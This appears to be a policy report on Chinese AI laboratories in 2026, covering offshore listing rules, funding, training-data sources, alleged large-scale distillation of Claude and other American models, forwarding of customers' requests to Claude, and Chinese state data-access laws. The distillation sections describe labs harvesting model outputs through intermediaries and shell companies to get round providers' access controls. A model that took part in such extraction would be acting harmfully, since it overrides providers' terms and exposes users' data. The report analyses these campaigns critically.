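| New shares in a private laboratory | Report above 10²³ operations, banned above 10²⁵ | Banned | Government approval, according to unnamed sources |
| Stake in a foreign venture fund that backs laboratories | Free up to US$2 million, or with contractual assurances | Same | Unclear whether the fund counts as American |
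| Shares bought on the Hong Kong exchange | Free, without special rights | Same | None reported |
| Purchase of the whole company | Exempt for some full buyouts | Same | Security review and export registration |

### Tighter rules for red-chip listings

The stock market is the widest remaining route for foreign capital, and Beijing decides which laboratories may use it. Until March 2023, a Chinese business with an offshore parent could list abroad without asking Beijing. Rules that took effect that month require companies to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) when they list overseas, according to China Briefing's *New Rules to Facilitate Overseas IPOs for Chinese Companies* (2023). The rules cover direct listings, in which a company registered in China sells its own shares abroad, and indirect listings, in which a company registered abroad sells shares in a business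 that operates mainly in China. Hong Kong counts as abroad. Z.ai's listing was direct and MiniMax's was indirect.

The CSRC made indirect listings much harder in 2026. According to CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs*, it confirmed on 17 March that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures, citing "opaque shareholding structures" and compliance risks. Unlike the NDRC's guidance, this statement was on the record. One person told Bloomberg that officials also feared capital flight.

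In June the CSRC had not yet banned companies with offshore parents from listing outside mainland China, and it cleared one of them, the self-driving company Momenta, to list in Hong Kong, as Qi (2026) reports in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*. By November it had told law firms that red-chip companies set up after the 2023 rules must move their registration to China before they list outside the mainland, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*.

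The same article reports that the CSRC had approved six red-chip listings in Hong Kong so far in 2026, down from 50 in 2025. It also cites a law firm's finding that a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings approved in 2025 had offshore holdings. That is only about 26, so the two counts for 2025 must use different definitions. Most of those 26 were red chips, which means at least 14, so red-chip approvals have fallen by more than half even on the lower count.

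The cut-off date favours MiniMax, whose first main subsidiary dates from November 2021. StepFun's founder started the company in April 2023, just after the rules took effect. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that StepFun decided to move onshore partly because so much of its money came from the state. It finished converting into a Chinese joint-stock company in late April 2026, according to a Chinese report cited in The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*. Its shareholders then included the Hong Kong government's investment company, so moving onshore did not shut out every investor from outside the mainland.

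### Moonshot moves its shareholders to China

Moonshot had more foreign money to move and took longer. It first asked for a waiver, according to The Next Web. In mid-May 2026 it emailed shareholders that it would start dismantling its red-chip structure, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

By August Moonshot was considering two ways to move foreign shareholders' stakes onshore, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Многословный (2026) in *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина*. The shareholders could set up investment companies inside China to hold their stakes, or cash out of the old company and buy in again through new Chinese entities. Moonshot seems to have chosen the cash-out. In November, Wall Street Journal sources said it was buying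 back the offshore stakes so that investors could put the money into its main Chinese company, according to wallstreet-online.

An invented example shows why this is awkward. A foreign fund paid US$10 million for a stake in Moonshot's Cayman company that is now worth US$100 million. The Cayman company buys the stake back for US$100 million, and the fund spends all of that money on shares in the Chinese company. The fund owns the same fraction of Moonshot as before and has no cash left from the buyback, but a tax office could treat the buyback as a sale and tax the US$90 million gain. The fund may also have to wait longer before it can sell its new shares, and when it does, it will need to follow China's currency rules to take the proceeds home.

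For American shareholders, the new shares could also count as a new investment under the outbound rule, which bans the purchase if Moonshot has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's lawyers and the Treasury may have found a solution, but there is no public report of one.

The change puts the list of Moonshot's direct shareholders in a Chinese registry and brings future share sales under Chinese law. It does not force out foreign shareholders, and CnTechPost reported that Moonshot planned a joint venture, a Chinese company with both Chinese and foreign owners, so that they could stay.

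None of this deterred investors. Moonshot's valuation rose from about US$18 billion in the spring to US$20 billion in May, US$31.5 billion in the summer and about US$50 billion in October. Annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a full year, grew even faster, from US$200 million in April to US$1 billion in August. Investors were therefore paying about 100 times revenue in May and 50 times in October. The valuation almost tripled while Beijing was telling Moonshot to refuse American money, which suggests that other investors easily replaced that money.

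Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, and people familiar with the plan expect it to raise up to US$5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. It has also considered selling shares in Shanghai at the same time. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed its interest in a dual listing to its need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Gordon explains that mainland exchanges give companies access to Chinese savers but few foreign investors, while Hong Kong does roughly the reverse. DeepSeek, which plans to list in Shanghai, has no offshore parent to unwind.

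A dispute about Moonshot's origins could still complicate a stock listing. Yang Zhilin and Moonshot's technology chief, Zhang Yutao, co-founded an earlier AI company, Recurrent.ai, in 2016 and remain directors of its holding company. In March 2026 lawyers for Recurrent wrote to Moonshot's investors, accusing the two men of misleading Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at its expense, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). Yang has denied the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Its sources said in October that the two sides were discussing a settlement. A company normally wants such claims resolved before it lists, because its prospectus has to disclose serious ones.

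### What Z.ai and MiniMax raised

Z.ai listed on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and raised about HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million). MiniMax listed the next day at HK$165 a share and raised about HK$4.8 billion (US$619 million). The private rounds that followed were much larger. DeepSeek's first outside round, five months later, raised about six times as much as the two listings combined.

Both prospectuses showed heavy losses. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. It spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, more than eight times its revenue. At that pace, the money from the listing would cover about 15 months of research and development.

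MiniMax lost US$512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of US$53 million. Much of this loss was an accounting effect. Its early investors could demand their money back, so accountants treated their preferred shares as debt. As MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew, and they recorded the increase as a loss although no money left the company. Excluding this and similar items, MiniMax lost about US$186 million, more than three times its revenue.

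The two companies disclosed different legal risks. Z.ai has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since January 2025. Disney and other film studios are suing MiniMax for copyright infringement over its video generator.

Buyers of Z.ai and MiniMax shares have also fared differently. Z.ai's shares rose about 2,000% in less than six months and then lost more than 85% of their peak value, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). On 1 December they traded at about HK$420, still 3.6 times the offer price. MiniMax's shares fell below their offer price in November. At the closing price on 25 November, MiniMax would have to issue about three times as many new shares as it did in July to raise the same sum.

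The CSRC, China's securities regulator, has also been slower since September to approve listings by AI, chip and humanoid robot companies. The Financial Times reported in November that the regulator had informally told banks about pausing share sales. StepFun, which had hoped to raise about US$500 million, has halted its listing.

### Capital or chips

The American laboratories have far more money. The figures below cover different periods and kinds of deal, so they give only a rough comparison.

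| Company | Money raised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US$122 billion committed in one round | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | US$119.5 billion share sale | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About US$22 billion in two rounds | June to November 2026 |
| Moonshot | A little over US$5.5 billion in total | To September 2026 |
| StepFun | About US$3.2 billion in two rounds | January and May 2026 |
| MiniMax | US$619 million in its listing, and at least US$1.6 billion in a later sale | January and July 2026 |
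| Z.ai | US$558 million in its listing | January 2026 |

The Anthropic figure comes from The Straits Times. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the base offering at about US$81 billion, so the Straits Times figure probably includes further share sales. Even the base offering is more than twice the total of the Chinese sums in the table. The internet groups' own teams are better funded, since Alibaba alone has committed US$53 billion over three years to AI and cloud computing.

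In *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, Constantin (2026) argues that American export controls restricted China's access to chips but never its access to capital, and points to the Western banks working on Moonshot's listing. The outbound investment rule does restrict some capital, but its exception for public securities leaves much of that gap open. How much the gap matters depends on whether the laboratories are short of money.

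The cost of a training run suggests that chips are a tighter limit than money. A modern Nvidia chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for roughly US$2 an hour. Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. At those rates, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models have used, would occupy all 20,000 chips for nearly five months and cost about US$140 million in rent. Moonshot has raised almost 40 times that amount, but it cannot use every chip for one run because it also needs them for experiments and for answering customers' questions. If its chips are the slower versions that Nvidia designed for China, the run would take even longer.

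DeepSeek's second funding round doubled in size while it was under way and raised about US$15 billion, mostly from Chinese investors. If the US government let Nvidia sell DeepSeek its advanced chips, the money would buy about 300,000 of them, assuming each costs US$50,000 including its share of the building and network.

The limits on capital and chips are connected, because a laboratory with enough money can get around some of the chip shortage. It can rent computers abroad, outbid others for the Nvidia chips already in China, or buy larger numbers of weaker Chinese chips. StepFun has lost its listing for now and MiniMax's share price has collapsed, so capital may well be the more urgent problem for both.

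Losing American investors would probably not slow research much at DeepSeek or Moonshot. DeepSeek raised its US$22 billion without any reported American lead investor, and Moonshot's valuation kept rising after the NDRC's guidance. If the US government closed the stock-market exception, the main effect would probably be a lower price for Moonshot's shares when it lists, and Chinese, Gulf or Singaporean investors could buy many of them.

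## Where the laboratories get training data

Most of the text used to train a large model comes from the open web, which all the laboratories can access regardless of who owns them. Buying shares in a laboratory does not give it any data. Ownership matters most when a laboratory belongs to a company with large platforms, although the law and the platforms' contracts with their users limit what it can use for training.

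### The open web

Anyone can download a copy of much of the web for free from Common Crawl, an American non-profit. In its first paper on its language models, from January 2024, DeepSeek describes combining 91 releases of that archive and deleting duplicates, which removed almost 90% of the documents. A laboratory's advantage in web text therefore comes mainly from how well it filters.

China's 2023 rules on public AI services require developers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law calls for it. Under a technical document from February 2024, developers should also reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, categories that include political material.

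Much Chinese writing and video sits inside apps such as WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, where outside crawlers can reach little of it. Since October 2025, Chinese unfair-competition law has also barred companies from using fraud or bypassing technical barriers to take data that another company lawfully holds. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore have less Chinese material than Tencent or ByteDance, though all four can reach the same English-language web.

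### Books and purchased data

Laboratories can also buy data from publishers, data brokers and firms that pay people to write or check answers. The contract determines whether the buyer may train on the material. Few of these contracts are public, so outsiders cannot rank the laboratories by what they have bought.

DeepSeek has used unlicensed books. In its 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images, it reported processing 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that distributes pirated copies. The site's operators wrote in January 2025 that they had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese. American laboratories have also used pirated books, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over them.

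A laboratory may buy training data without the consent of the people who wrote it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. They had reached Claude through intermediaries that logged the conversations and sold them.

### A parent company's platforms

Alibaba has published direct evidence that a parent company's data was used to train a model. Its 2021 paper on M6, an early model for Chinese text and images, lists e-commerce among the sources of training data. Product listings are useful for training such a model because sellers have already matched each picture with a description.

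ByteDance owns the original files and captions of the videos on Douyin, which an outside laboratory could at best collect piecemeal. It has not fully disclosed the training material for its video generator, Seedance, so Douyin's contribution is unknown. The right to use material for training can depend on a contract. In July 2024, authors on ByteDance's fiction platform, Fanqie Novel, protested against a new clause that let the platform use their books for AI training, and the platform then offered them a way to remove it.

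Private messages are the most sensitive case. Tencent can technically read WeChat messages because the app does not encrypt them from end to end. The company said in 2018 that it did not store users' chats or analyse their content. But Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2020 that WeChat was analysing files sent between accounts registered outside China and using the results to censor accounts registered in China. Users were unlikely to expect this use of their files, though it doesn't show that Tencent's models have learned from private chats.

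China's personal information law generally requires a company to get a person's separate consent before giving that person's data to another company, including another subsidiary of the same parent. The law does not cover anonymised data or product descriptions that contain no personal information.

### Data from High-Flyer and minority investors

The same consent rule applies to an investor that owns only a few percent of a laboratory, and such an investor has less reason to share data. Tencent owns about 4% of DeepSeek. If Tencent gave DeepSeek valuable customer data, it would bear the full cost, receive about 4% of any gain in DeepSeek's value, and strengthen a competitor to its own models.

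The published deal terms do not mention customer data. MiniMax must cap two kinds of dealings with Alibaba each year, cloud services and the use of MiniMax's models. A product partnership does not automatically give a laboratory its partner's data either. Tencent can run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers, so a conversation in its Yuanbao app need not reach DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's papers do not mention High-Flyer's market data among its training sources, but they describe those sources only briefly, so the omission is weak evidence that the data was not used. Price records would also be of little use for teaching a model to write or program, and a fund's contracts with exchanges and data vendors usually restrict sharing the data. High-Flyer is known to have contributed money, staff and computers. No public evidence shows that its trading data, or any minority investor's customer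 data, has reached a laboratory, but a private transfer would be hard for outsiders to detect.

### Public-sector data

Chinese policy treats government data as an economic resource. Guidelines from December 2022 separate the right to hold data from the right to process it and the right to sell products made from it. A government body can authorise an operator to make products from the body's records, normally for up to five years. The guidelines also favour keeping the raw records where they are and letting outsiders use only the results. This arrangement works much better for a bank checking a borrower's tax history than for a laboratory that wants to copy millions of documents.

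State-backed bodies also release text datasets. In 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a 104-gigabyte dataset taken from Chinese websites and screened for content. It contains roughly 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. Any laboratory can download it, even one without a state shareholder.

Government contracts may give the laboratories more data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese facial-recognition companies whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software. The companies got the data as suppliers, not because the state owned them. Z.ai may gain less data this way because its government customers mostly run its models on their own premises.

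### Users' conversations

A hosted service gives its owner a steady supply of real questions and signs of which answers worked, such as whether a programmer accepts or rewrites a piece of code. Laboratories with popular apps benefit most from this. Under the February 2024 document, providers should get users' authorisation before training on what they type and give them an easy way to refuse.

The phone maker Xiaomi may have used a free trial to gather training data. Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved sessions between its MiMo models and their users, then replayed them through Claude to produce training material. Most of this activity began as an extended free trial was ending. The timing fits Anthropic's suspicion that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect data, but companies also offer free trials to win customers.

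Users can rarely check what a provider keeps. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links. Someone later opened links sent to MiniMax's cloud, even when Dragos had asked for nothing to be stored, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. MiniMax replied that its security system had stored the links and opened some to look for threats, but that it had not kept full conversations and had since deleted the links. The finding doesn't show that MiniMax trained on the data.

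### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, gives a small example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This teaches the model to imitate worked solutions that would have been expensive to produce from scratch.

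Distillation is legal and common, and laboratories often use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. The main barrier to distilling a competitor's model is contractual. American laboratories' terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. American companies have broken such terms too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

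A laboratory can also do this whoever its shareholders are. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers, many with military links, trained small specialised models this way.

Some distillation may happen by accident. DeepSeek said in the supplementary material to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately added synthetic data in the last stage of pretraining. That statement does not cover training after pretraining, which most of the accusations concern.

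### The volumes that Anthropic reports

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 8 September American security agencies accused six companies, without giving a volume for each. Two days later Anthropic accused seven laboratories and gave volumes for five of them, totalling about 190 million exchanges.

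| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | Average per day, September figures | Named by the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 | Yes |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Yes |
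| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – | Yes |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – | No |
| StepFun | – | – | – | Yes |

Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the September total, although it has more data of its own than any of the independent laboratories. A company that owns large platforms can evidently still want a stronger model's answers. Alibaba's targets included worked solutions to programming problems, and shopping data contains few of these.

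Neither Anthropic nor the agencies named ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, but that does not clear them. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account.

An exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude for research and engineering. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells access to American models, and infers that the service's purpose was to harvest customers' conversations. The September report gives no count of the conversations collected.

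### How firm the attribution is

Anthropic explained its evidence most fully in February. It compared internet addresses, request metadata and the technical infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

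This evidence is detailed, and a campaign tied to named employees would be hard to attribute to anyone outside their company. But only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders cannot check the volumes or how it separated a laboratory's requests from those of other customers using the same intermediaries. The identification of the companies therefore seems more reliable than the exact counts.

VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has separately linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' reasoning. This adds some support, since OpenAI would have drawn on its own records.

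### The American agencies' statement

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

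The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used but contains little evidence, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after that period. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, Grok 4 or GPT-5 came out. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but the advisory does not distinguish them from the originals.

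It also calls DeepSeek's quoted training cost of US$5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's V3 report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

The claim about Kimi K3 matters more because K3 is close to the best American models. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported two days later that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it described Z.ai trying to distil Fable and giving up. Its account of Moonshot is mainly about the older Opus models. The two public accounts do not match on this point, though the agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

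The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a word that American intelligence agencies conventionally use for a probability of 55% to 80%. Saying that the government knew about the campaigns is also a much weaker claim than saying it directed them. Reuters found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but a government can promote a technique without knowing whose models a company is copying.

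### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. If Chinese laboratories can match American models at low cost, customers have less reason to pay American prices. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. It attributes part of China's progress to copying rather than to a failure of the controls.

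OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives in February to complain about DeepSeek, and Anthropic wrote to the Senate in June to complain about Alibaba, according to Caixin Global. Between the two letters, the White House described "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the State Department sent a cable instructing diplomats to raise the matter abroad, according to TechRadar.

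Caixin Global also says that the two companies championed the investigation behind the September advisory. The agencies probably relied heavily on the companies' records, so they do not independently confirm Anthropic's account.

The accusers may be right even though they have an interest in the matter. Anthropic admits in its report that laboratories it had tried to keep out used Claude 190 million times, which is embarrassing for the company. It would have little reason to describe its defences failing on that scale if it were inventing the threat.

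### Replies from China and from critics

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. It later described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on 9 September that China's progress came from technological self-reliance and open cooperation, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these statements addresses the evidence against a particular company.

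In a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side made no firm commitment.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A model can benefit from both distillation and a better architecture, so Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers even if it is right about the architecture.

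Some American companies object to how the accusers frame the problem. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It asked policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with the latter through targeted legal and commercial measures. These companies also have interests at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Meta released an open-weight model in August that it had trained partly by distillation.

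The accusers have lobbied instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Copyright is hard to apply because American law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. China's ban on obtaining competitors' data by fraud might apply, but it's unclear whether a model's answers count as data that its developer holds.

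### How much the models owe to distillation

The reported volumes are large for one stage of training but small for pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would total about 24 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many.

Post-training, which teaches a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions, needs far fewer examples than pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes about 800,000 for one important stage. Even if DeepSeek discarded nine in ten of its July exchanges, it would have more than that left. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly affect post-training and releases between flagship models, while limits on computing power would hurt large pretraining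 runs.

The best evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on American models is that two of them slowed down when access became harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Moonshot also slowed down and turned to models from Google and Meta, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which relays Reuters.

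These accounts come from unnamed people. New American limits on renting chips abroad also arrived in the same month, so the two causes are hard to separate. Z.ai also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which it says matches models three or four times its size. Distillation therefore seems to save the laboratories time and money, but the public evidence does not show that it is the core of their strategy, as the agencies claim.

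### Customers' conversations sent to Claude

In its September report, Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, passing off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping some of the exchanges for training. Such exchanges would be ideal material because the questions come from real customers and a stronger model answered them. This second accusation caused the laboratories more trouble in Beijing than the first.

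Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. That is a little over 1% of the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot between May and July, but Anthropic gives no total for forwarded requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek selected requests from people using its models through certain third-party coding tools. Xiaomi, by contrast, answered users with its own model and sent the sessions to Claude afterwards.

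Some of the forwarded material was sensitive:

- A Moonshot user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage of one person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.
- An engineer building a system for a state-owned company exposed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies through Moonshot.
- Engineers working for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek to build a tool that compares people's movements with police records.
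- A technician handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry exposed a database login through DeepSeek.

In these cases, data that users had given to a Chinese company reached an American one, the opposite of the direction that Western governments usually worry about. If Anthropic's account is right, this happened because the laboratories wanted better training data, not because a shareholder or government had asked for it.

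### The CAC's inquiry

The CAC, China's internet regulator, responded within two weeks. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported on 22 September, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials visited the companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had leaked to the United States in breach of Chinese data law.

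*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It did not focus on Alibaba, whose distillation campaign was more than six times the size of Moonshot's. This suggests that the CAC cared much more about Chinese data leaving the country than about distillation. It is also weak evidence against the idea that the government had approved everything the laboratories were doing, at least with regard to the forwarding.

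Chinese officials did not publicly concede anything. Mao Ning said she was not aware of the details and objected to attacks on China, according to UDN's *涉將敏感數據傳至Claude 美媒：陸調查DeepSeek、月之暗面*. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster had already warned on 19 September that using Anthropic amounted to giving data to America. Anthropic's report partly supports that warning, since the company could describe the Chengdu footage only because it had examined what users sent.

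When The Information published its story, the CAC had not decided on a penalty and was still assessing how serious the violations were and whether they were intentional. No outcome is publicly known as of early December 2026. The inquiry has not visibly hindered DeepSeek. In October the company completed its registration to export technology, and in November the new shareholders from its second funding round, including several state-owned companies, appeared in the registry.

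## The Chinese state's legal powers to obtain data

The CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot is based on data law. Police and intelligence agencies have separate powers, which matter more to foreign users wondering who could read their conversations with a Chinese chatbot.

### The duties in the statutes

Critics of Chinese technology companies usually cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. It sets out no procedure or penalty, but later articles do. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary" help. Article 16 lets their officers question people and consult or take files, provided they have approval and show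 identification. The law also forbids officers to exceed their powers and lets anyone report abuses, but it does not require a court to approve requests.

The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. This includes every laboratory with a website or an app. Network operators must help police and state security agencies. This duty is in Article 30 of the version in force since 1 January 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Older writing cites it as Article 28, its number in the earlier version. The penalty for refusing is in Article 70, which CSET's translation omits but a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa includes.

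Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the provision that deals most directly with data. It requires the organisations and people concerned to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", which the law does not describe.

| Provision | Who may ask | What the company must give | Penalty for refusing |
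|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7, 14 and 16 | Intelligence arms of state security, the police and the military | Necessary help, answers, files | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support and assistance | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 51 | The CAC and other regulators | Cooperation with inspections | Up to 500,000 yuan |
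| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | Data | Up to 500,000 yuan |
| Generative-AI measures, Article 19 | The CAC and other regulators | Details of training data and algorithms, and technical help | Warning, then suspension of the service |

Managers can also face personal fines of up to 100,000 yuan under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

The fines for companies that refuse the police are small. A fine of 500,000 yuan is about US$74,000 at the exchange rate CSET uses, which DeepSeek would earn in under 40 minutes at the annualised revenue Liang reported in September. By comparison, a company that fails to remove banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its licence. Either lawmakers expected few companies to refuse the police, or they relied on other forms of pressure, such as detention and the regulators' control over which chatbots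 may operate.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule. If a French judge ordered DeepSeek to produce conversations stored in Hangzhou, the company would need that approval to comply. If it complied without approval, it could in serious cases be fined up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum fine for refusing to give data to the Chinese police.

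### Limits on officials and rules for chatbots

The Personal Information Protection Law also binds the state. Under Article 34, a state body may handle personal information only within its legal powers and only as far as its duties require. Article 35 requires it to inform the people concerned, unless the law demands secrecy or informing them would hinder its work. But Article 13 lets a company hand over personal information without the user's consent when the law requires it, so a user's refusal does not block a police request. If a state body breaks these rules, the law makes higher officials mainly responsible for correcting it.

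The generative-AI measures of 2023 require public chatbots to complete a filing, which includes a security assessment and details of the algorithm. By 1 November 2025, 611 services had done so, and another 306 applications built on filed models had completed a simpler local registration, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT* (2025). Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it. The measures do not require companies to continuously send the CAC copies of users' conversations, and they forbid companies to pass on users' inputs unlawfully. However, a company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must keep records and report the matter.

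The police may get broader inspection powers too. Draft rules that the public security ministry published in November 2025 would let officers scan companies' networks remotely for weaknesses, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). Officers would also visit operators of more sensitive networks at least once a year.

### A request for one user's conversations

Suppose that an engineer in Berlin has used a Hangzhou laboratory's chatbot for a year, and that the laboratory keeps her conversations on servers in China. The local state security bureau suspects that she is recruiting a Chinese defence scientist and wants to read them. The request would probably go like this:

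1. The bureau chooses a legal basis. For a spying case, the Counter-Espionage Law as revised in 2023 lets officers obtain data once the head of a state security bureau at city level or above has approved. In an ordinary criminal case, the head of the police unit handling the case can approve a request for electronic evidence. Neither route needs a judge.
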